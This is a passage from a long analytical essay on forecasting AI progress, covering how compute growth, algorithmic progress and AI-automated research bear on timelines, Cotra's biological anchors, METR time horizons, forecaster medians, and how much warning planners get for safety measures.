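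However, this extrapolates from experiments that used at most about 10^18 FLOP to 2023 budgets of around 10^22. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested equations that allowed for gains of this kind and found their effect negligible. Ho adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds data and model size fixed and finds progress of only about 1.6x a year.

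### If compute stopped growing

If the gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would also limit what better algorithms add. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises.

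But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because laboratories were scaling up. With a fixed budget, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

Compute also matters because researchers need it to test ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker describe this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

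dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast algorithms improve, A is their current efficiency, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but their growth rate would fall towards zero. With β equal to 1, for example, they would improve by the same amount each year rather than the same multiple.

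In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour. They set α to 0.67, based on an estimate for OpenAI, so labour counts for about twice as much as compute. They put OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6x a year.

The table below applies both versions to the three compute scenarios. It sets λ/β so that algorithms improve 3x a year while compute grows 5x. It assumes that experimental compute grows as fast as the largest training run, that staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year, and that algorithmic progress responds immediately to a slowdown in compute growth, though in reality it would lag by some months.

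| Scenario | Effective compute by end of 2030 if algorithms always improve 3x a year | If progress depends on experiments alone | If it depends on experiments and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained growth | 51,000x | 51,000x | 51,000x |
| Slowing growth | 6,300x | 1,500x | 2,600x |
| Flat spending | 410x | 15x | 52x |

In the flat-spending scenario, algorithms improve only 1.3x a year if they depend on experiments alone, and 1.8x if researchers contribute too. If hiring also stopped, the 52x in the last column would fall to about 10x. Multiplying any compute forecast by 3x a year, as is common, therefore makes a slowdown look much milder than it would be under either version of the equation. Whitfill and colleagues find that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons, or cut it by about 45% once the model includes researchers.

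### When AI supplies the labour

AI systems could also supply the research labour in this equation. If they did, better algorithms would provide more labour on the same chips, because each chip could run more copies of a model, or a better one. The extra labour would then improve the algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs.

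Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. With a return of 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. That provides 2.3 times as much AI labour, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last. With a return of 0.8, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by only about 1.7, and progress slows down.

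Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, helped develop this condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of the return. Davidson and Daniel Eth put it between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. An estimate from computer chess was 0.83.

Tadepalli objects that in such models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

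Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. With AI doing half of all research tasks at unlimited speed, research would go only twice as fast if progress on one task could never make up for a lack of progress on another, and about six times as fast under Tadepalli's main assumption. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more and more tasks.

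Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that drew on the published uncertainties. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The wide disagreement over algorithmic progress therefore makes it uncertain whether AI research could accelerate by itself.

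Cunningham and colleagues approach the same question through how much each gain in capability speeds up research. They take the return to research as about 1, and estimate that capability rises 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Acceleration then sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5 (about 15%) more productive. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would have to make research about seven times more productive every year to meet that threshold.

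They think the current figure is lower. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this estimate very likely too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose by an average of 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The recent gain could be higher than that average. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years as a whole than about the present.

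### Experiments or labour

Much of this disagreement comes from what each model leaves out. Tadepalli's model has no experimental compute, so a shortage of it can't stop an explosion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's main model has no labour, so it rules out an explosion by assumption. Choosing between them requires knowing whether labour can replace experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to determine whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with more researchers can manage with fewer chips, perhaps by choosing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, extra researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu found that the two are substitutes under one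 statistical model, but complements under another that accounted for how large the leading AI models had become.

The size of the leading models affects how many experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest model. If a laboratory's compute and models both grow fivefold, it can then run no more experiments than before. If small experiments are just as informative, it can run five times as many. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable inventions, since the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

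### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's model research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. To calculate this, Anthropic sorted the research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far Claude had automated each. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and, as Tadepalli points out, did not publish the task list, so outsiders can't check the result.

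Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

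These figures measure activity more than progress, because writing eight times as much code doesn't mean having eight times as many good ideas. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a somewhat better measure, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code that represented very high effort, which rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before comes closer to measuring progress, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more chips, and a one-time doubling in the pace of research can still fall short of the threshold.

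A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe also provides direct evidence of diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so a better agent or a different task could produce different results.

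A related worry is that AI will speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two equally costly processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost almost halves, but any further gains must come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, particularly on problems where a computer can check the answer cheaply.

### What a slowdown in compute would be worth

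This dispute affects how reassuring the slowing and flat-spending scenarios should be. If labour can't replace experiments, a compute slowdown limits training runs and also slows algorithmic progress. If spending is flat and algorithmic progress depends on experiments alone, effective compute would take four years to grow as much as it does in one year of sustained growth. People preparing for more capable systems would then have far more time than the compute figures alone suggest.

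If AI labour can replace experiments, slower growth in compute offers much less protection. A laboratory could stop enlarging its training runs and use the chips it already has to run more and better AI researchers each year. Algorithms might then improve faster than 3x a year even with flat spending, and anyone tracking only the size of the largest training run would miss this progress. The 410x in the table could therefore be too low.

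Even then, the acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at software, mathematics and optimising algorithms, but more slowly at messier work. That would still be serious if the feared harm were done through software, as in automated hacking, but we could infer less from it about dangers that depend on judgment or physical work.

Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Until laboratories publish the answers, anyone who relies on slower compute growth to provide more time is also assuming that AI labour can't replace experiments.

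## Turning the trends into a range of dates

Forecasters have two main ways to get from compute to dates. They can estimate how much compute human-level work requires, which nobody has measured, and then ask when a developer could afford it. Or they can extend a measure of capability that is already rising, such as METR's time horizon, at a speed that depends on how fast compute grows. This second method relies on the trend holding far outside the observed range.

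### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain does human-level work, so it gives a rough idea of how much computation is enough. Carey compared OpenAI's 2018 trend with three brain-based milestones, converted here from petaflop/s-days:

| Milestone | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Simulating one brain for 18 years | 6 × 10^26 |
| AlphaGo Zero's games | Simulating one brain for 285 years of Go | 9 × 10^27 |
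| Evolution | Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

The first two rows assume that simulating a brain takes 10^18 operations a second, the median of a set of published estimates. Those estimates range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25, so the childhood milestone could be anywhere from 2 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^33 FLOP.

A system trained with that much compute would match an eighteen-year-old only if it learned as efficiently as a brain, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Carey added the second milestone because AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person 285 years of nonstop one-hour games.

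Carey guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take less compute than the evolution milestone, because human designers supply most of the algorithm. He couldn't say whether it would come before or after the AlphaGo Zero milestone. General intelligence should take more examples to learn than Go does, but a system can start from existing knowledge, and a simulated brain may perform many operations that thinking doesn't need.

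If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest training run would have passed the childhood milestone by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 roughly reached it in July 2025. The AlphaGo Zero milestone falls in 2027 under both sustained and slowing growth, and in 2028 under flat spending. The lowest and highest estimates differ by eleven orders of magnitude, so reaching these milestones suggests at most that a shortage of training compute may no longer be what keeps AI below human level.

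### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the method much further in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much compute. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

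For four of her six estimates, or anchors, she used this formula:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs in the time a person would take to absorb the same data for one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 for a brain-like network and 7.5 × 10^8 for the genome anchor, which allows one for each byte of the human genome. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with α at about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, which is how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model helped. (This is not METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do.)

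H was her largest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word, H is about a second. If the model has to practise learning whole new skills, each example could last months or years. She considered values from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), so H alone could change the answer by a factor of a billion.

The other two anchors are based more directly on biology. The evolution anchor assumes that 10^21 creatures with nervous systems like a small worm's each performed 10^4 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 operations. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 operations a second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this second estimate about a thousandfold, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP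 and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built the model.

The table gives the resulting medians, as Epoch AI summarises them, with the weights from Cotra's own text:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
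| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

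The same anchors give much earlier dates with the growth rates measured since. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since mid-2020, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 is worth about 6 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. Under sustained growth, effective compute then grows 15x a year. For the other scenarios, suppose that algorithmic progress depends on experiments and slows along with compute. Effective compute then grows 4.7x a year after 2027 under slowing growth, and 2x a year under flat spending. The largest run would reach each anchor's median in these years:

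| Anchor | Sustained growth | Slowing growth | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2031 | 2039 |
| Long horizon | 2032 | 2035 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2035 | 2041 | 2061 |

The evolution anchor requires nine orders of magnitude more compute than the short-horizon anchor. Compute would grow by that much in less than eight years if growth is sustained, but would take thirty years if spending stays flat. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters much less if compute keeps growing fast, though sustained growth is hard to believe after 2030. The dates also slip if the largest run at the end of 2026 is no bigger than Grok 4's, by less than a year in the first column and by more than three years in the last.

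The table omits the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, because Grok 4 passed it. By the same calculation, matching Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP, ten times that anchor's median, yet no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, though Cotra had already given it little weight.

### Why the 2050 date moved

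In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. A later comparison by Epoch AI lists her new probabilities as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She changed her estimate mainly because she now required less of the model. She had been picturing one that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help to automate everything else.

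Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had rejected the method altogether. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he offered, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the anchors are useful for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so if anyone finds a cleverer route, transformative AI should arrive sooner.

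Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year. Epoch AI later measured 10.7x, the product of 3.6x from compute and 3.0x from algorithms. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed algorithms would improve only about 1.3x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap.

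She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative task, because researchers can't directly optimise for something no model has yet done. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its median date was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into it two years later, the median moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches what people in the field now expect. That match is reassuring about the model's structure, but it doesn't test whether the date is right.

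The choice of anchors attracted most of the ridicule but turned out to matter less. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. Two critics had identified the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

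The same weakness affects the dates in the table above. If algorithms have improved 10x a year since 2020, which is Anson Ho's best guess, sustained growth reaches the medium-horizon anchor in early 2027 instead of 2030. If they have improved only 2x a year, it reaches the anchor in late 2031.

### A rule for extending the time horizon

The second method doesn't require anyone to know how much compute is enough. Whitfill and colleagues start from METR's time horizon and work out how its growth would change if compute grew more slowly. They make three main assumptions:

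- A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, so their growth rate settles at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of experimental compute.
- Training runs and experiments each take a constant share of a laboratory's R&D compute.

With growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale, the first assumption gives:

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

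Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. By the other two assumptions, both terms in the brackets are proportional to the growth of R&D compute. Horizons and compute had each grown at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if s stayed constant. If it continues to do so, the result is a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

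They tested whether s is constant within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If it is, each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic chart of horizon against training compute, and all the lines should have the same slope. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for each group's own starting level (R² = 0.906).

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with little data for its size. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the R² to 0.949.

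The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and the team inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. It also tests only how the horizon responds to training compute. Comparing models that use the same algorithms can't test the more contentious assumption that algorithmic progress would slow along with growth in compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute slows. If the flattening in the test is real, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

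OpenAI's more recent plans also point to a mild slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean power growing 2.5x a year, compared with 3x from 2023 to 2025. Compute grows faster than power as chips become more efficient.

### The rule applied to the three scenarios

Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months while compute grows 5x a year. If compute grows only 2.5x a year, the doubling time rises to 4 × (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5), or about 7 months. At 1.5x a year it is about 16 months.

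If the horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026, it must grow 125-fold, or almost exactly seven doublings, to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Under sustained growth, each doubling takes 4 months, so the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 28 months, in spring 2029. Under slowing growth, the first three doublings take all of 2027 and the other four take 7 months each, for a total of 40 months, which gives spring 2030. Under flat spending, it takes about 9 years, until early 2036.

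These depend on the starting value, which is poorly known. METR's 16 hours from March 2026 was only a lower bound, and if horizons have doubled every four months since then, the figure at the end of the year would be above 70 hours. The table shows how many years the increase to 2,000 hours takes when one input changes at a time:

| Inputs | Sustained growth | Slowing growth | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
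| 16 hours, doubling every 4 months at 5x | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Start at 64 hours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Doubling every 7 months at 5x | 4.1 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Require 80% success, starting at 3.2 hours | 3.1 | 4.7 | 12 |

The last row assumes that the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of the horizon at 50%. In every row, slowing growth delays the date by between six months and about two years compared with sustained growth, while flat spending delays it by about five to twelve years. Within a column, a disagreement about the doubling time can shift the date by as much as the difference between the first two scenarios.

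The rule also gives earlier dates than those from Whitfill and colleagues, who devised it. With the inputs in the first row, the horizon reaches a working month, about 167 hours, in early 2028 under both sustained and slowing growth, and in 2031 under flat spending. Their date without any slowdown was 2029, mainly because they extended a seven-month doubling time. Progress has since been faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, so doubling every seven months would have led to about seven hours by March 2026, less than half of what METR then measured.

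### Where the rule breaks

That acceleration is a problem for the rule itself as well as its inputs. The doubling time fell from seven months to about four without a matching rise in the growth of training compute, so something else contributed, probably reasoning models and the reinforcement learning used to train them. If that was a one-time gain, the four-month doubling time is too short to project forward. If gains of this kind continue, slower compute growth will delay progress less than the rule implies. METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up also suggests that progress depends on more than compute growth.

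The rule also assumes that AI systems doing research do not speed up progress. This affects the flat-spending column most, because nine years is a long time for laboratories to have increasingly capable AI researchers without progressing faster. For anyone who thinks AI labour can replace experiments, nine years is an upper limit. Falling returns to reinforcement learning, which Ord expects, would make the dates later.

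The scenarios describe the largest training run, but the rule uses R&D compute. The two can diverge, as they did at OpenAI in 2025. The rule also leaves out the delay between getting new chips and having better models.

The dates also depend on extrapolating to tasks that no one has used to test a model. Going from one month to one year might be easier than going from one hour to twelve, since much year-long work breaks down into shorter pieces. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the laboratories, where work continues even though many employees may leave within a year. But feedback on a year-long project arrives slowly, which makes it hard to train a model on such projects. Even a 2,000-hour horizon would not show that a model could do an ordinary job, where failing half the time would be unacceptable.

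The rule can be tested. If the growth of R&D compute falls by half for a year or more while horizons keep doubling every four months, the rule is wrong and compute is a poor basis for estimating dates.

### What forecasters expect

Other forecasts combine these trends with judgment, and they refer to different events. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions. One member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has recorded how his median forecast changed. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers.

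| Forecast | Date made | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, which also needs robotic skills | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, one member | July 2025 | AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks | 2033 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
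| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's rows, the median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so they gave roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of it happening by 2050, and their unconditional median is later.

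Forecasts also change a great deal. When Epoch AI made its comparison, Metaculus had a median of 2039, seven years later than its current date for general AI. The AI Futures Project member moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031 after new timeline models gave earlier dates, then to 2033 after his group corrected those models, all within eight months. Cotra's median moved about ten years earlier in two years. So a forecaster's current median is a weak guide to what the same person will think in three years, which is about the gap between some of the compute scenarios.

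No forecast of AGI can be graded yet, but the dates for some smaller predictions have passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an expert survey that asked for dates on 32 specific milestones. The median expert expected AI to handle telephone banking at a human standard by 2022, but the article says this had not been achieved when it was written. It also says that deciding when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective. An expert can be wrong by a few years in either direction simply because the question didn't specify how well AI had to perform.

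Forecasts of compute growth have been easier to check. Carey was right to treat 3.5 to 10 years as an upper bound on how long OpenAI's trend could last, and Cotra's figures for spending and prices held up well. Forecasters have been less accurate about the capabilities that more compute would produce. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimated progress.

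### How much of the disagreement concerns compute

Slower compute growth delays the forecast dates less than one might expect. With the first row of inputs, replacing sustained growth with flat spending moves a work-year horizon from 2029 to 2036. Somebody who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore have reasons besides slow compute growth. They may think results on tidy software tasks overstate what models can do, or that returns will fall. They may also have a more demanding event in mind, such as beating good professionals in every occupation, which a single difficult occupation is enough to delay.

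People who expect AI to take over its own research disagree with forecasters who expect slower progress mainly about labour and experiments. Both groups may use the same compute projection and still arrive at dates ten years apart.

Whether a forecast uses compute at all makes a larger difference. Epoch AI lists a method called semi-informative priors, which starts mainly from how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success. It gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2100, against Cotra's original 47% and 78%. The trends since 2020 are a good reason to put more weight on compute-based methods, because systems have improved roughly as those methods would suggest. But the gap shows how much a date around 2030 depends on assuming that capability will keep rising with compute up to human level.

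Compute has more influence on how forecasters spread their probability over the years. Cotra's 2022 revision gave 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. That is almost 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s and only 1 point a year in the 2040s. She explained that spending was rising quickly from a low base, and that it would become much harder to increase once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. The faster compute grows, the more new levels of it developers try each year, and one of those levels may turn out to be enough.

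By this reasoning, each year before about 2030 should get more probability than each year after it, because limits on money, chips and power are likely to take effect around then. If spending levels off in 2028 and AI still can't do most human work or its own research, forecasters who rely on compute should move their median date later by years rather than months.

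## Comparing the warning available with the time preparation takes

Whether a forecast is a reason to act now depends on how long preparation takes. If a safeguard takes four years to build and the danger is at least ten years away, nobody has to hurry. If the danger might arrive in three years, work should already have begun. The general rule is:

latest start = early plausible arrival date − lead time

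The lead time includes any hiring, drafting, construction and testing.

### Why the rule uses an early date

Forecasters usually quote medians, but a measure timed to be ready by the median date has an even chance of being late. A government that planned around Cotra's revised median of 2040 would start a four-year measure in 2036. By her figures, there is a 35% chance that transformative AI will already exist by then. She puts the chance at 15% by 2030, so to keep the risk of being late to 15%, the government would have to start in 2026.

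The best date to have a measure ready depends on the costs of being early and late. If each year that the measure is ready before it is needed costs $1 billion, and each year that the danger exists without it costs $9 billion, the cheapest plan on average is to be ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the danger has already arrived. Finishing slightly later would save $1 billion per year of delay in the 90% of cases where the danger has not yet arrived, and cost $9 billion per year of delay in the other 10%. The expected saving and the expected loss are equal, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The median arrival date would be the right target only if being early cost as much per year as being late.

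A measure might need four years when the capability it prepares for has a 10% chance of arriving within three. By the rule, work should have started a year ago, but starting now is still worthwhile. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, it is about 3.5% a year, so a measure begun today has a 13% chance of being late, and one begun a year from now has a 16% chance. A simpler version that took two years would have a 7% chance of being late, and could fill the gap while the full measure was under way.

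Another option is to wait for a clear warning sign, but this works only if the time between the sign and the danger is at least as long as preparation takes. A measure that takes four years to prepare requires at least four years' notice.

### The warning that compute gives

Large data centres provide some warning because they are hard to hide and slow to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI tracks their progress through satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

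The number of chips expected at a data centre limits how much training compute it can supply, and an analyst can estimate that limit for Meta's Hyperion site more than a year before the site is finished. Hyperion is expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which at 40% utilisation could do about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The sustained growth scenario reaches 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027, so a run of that size would need about 200 days at Hyperion, or several sites working together.

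The limit is approximate because outsiders can't see all the computing capacity. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Two years' notice is also too short for a measure that takes four years. New chip factories take four to five years to build, which gives longer notice, but only of the total supply, not of who will get the chips.

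People also can't tell from the hardware which abilities a model will have. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for models to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, the fastest of which cost about $50. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

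The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* adds that nobody was defending the simulated network, and that a technical error gave the models extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company. But specialists who had tested earlier models still misjudged how soon a new one would pass, and satellite images of data centres would not have corrected their forecast.

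A test result can still warn people who aren't yet exposed. The institute thinks similar cyber abilities may appear in 2027 in models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. From December 2026, that leaves defenders between one month and about a year. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot patch. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. Organisations can carry out measures like these quickly, so they can still help after such a late warning.

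### Indicators to watch

The table lists the main indicators, with a reading of each that should change a plan.

| Indicator | Latest value | Reading that should change the plan | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing 2.5x a year | Below 1.5x for longer than one chip generation | Use the flat-spending dates |
| Time to build a gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | Under one year | Stop counting on two years' notice of larger runs |
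| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Nothing larger in operation by mid-2028 | Move from sustained to slowing growth |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rising 14 points a year | Over 20 points in a year, without faster growth in compute | Treat dates based on compute as too late |
| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic, measured by METR | About twice the earlier pace | Another doubling without faster growth in compute | Expect no extra time from a compute slowdown |
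| Tests of dangerous abilities | Two models solved Zero Energy | Models pass a new test sooner than its builders predicted | Start measures against that harm at once |
| Open-weight models | Similar cyber abilities possible in 2027 | One passes a test that only restricted models had passed | Stop relying on developers' safeguards |

The thresholds are judgments, and other planners might reasonably set them higher or lower. Writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away a surprising result.

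The hardware indicators give the longest notice but the least information about what to prepare for. Tests identify a specific danger, but a model that passes one already has the ability. Planners who wait for test results can therefore use only measures with short lead times. Measures that take longer to prepare have to start on the weaker evidence from hardware and trends.

### How long preparations take

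Among measures with a known timetable, laws take longest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU has now postponed the Act's first duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028.

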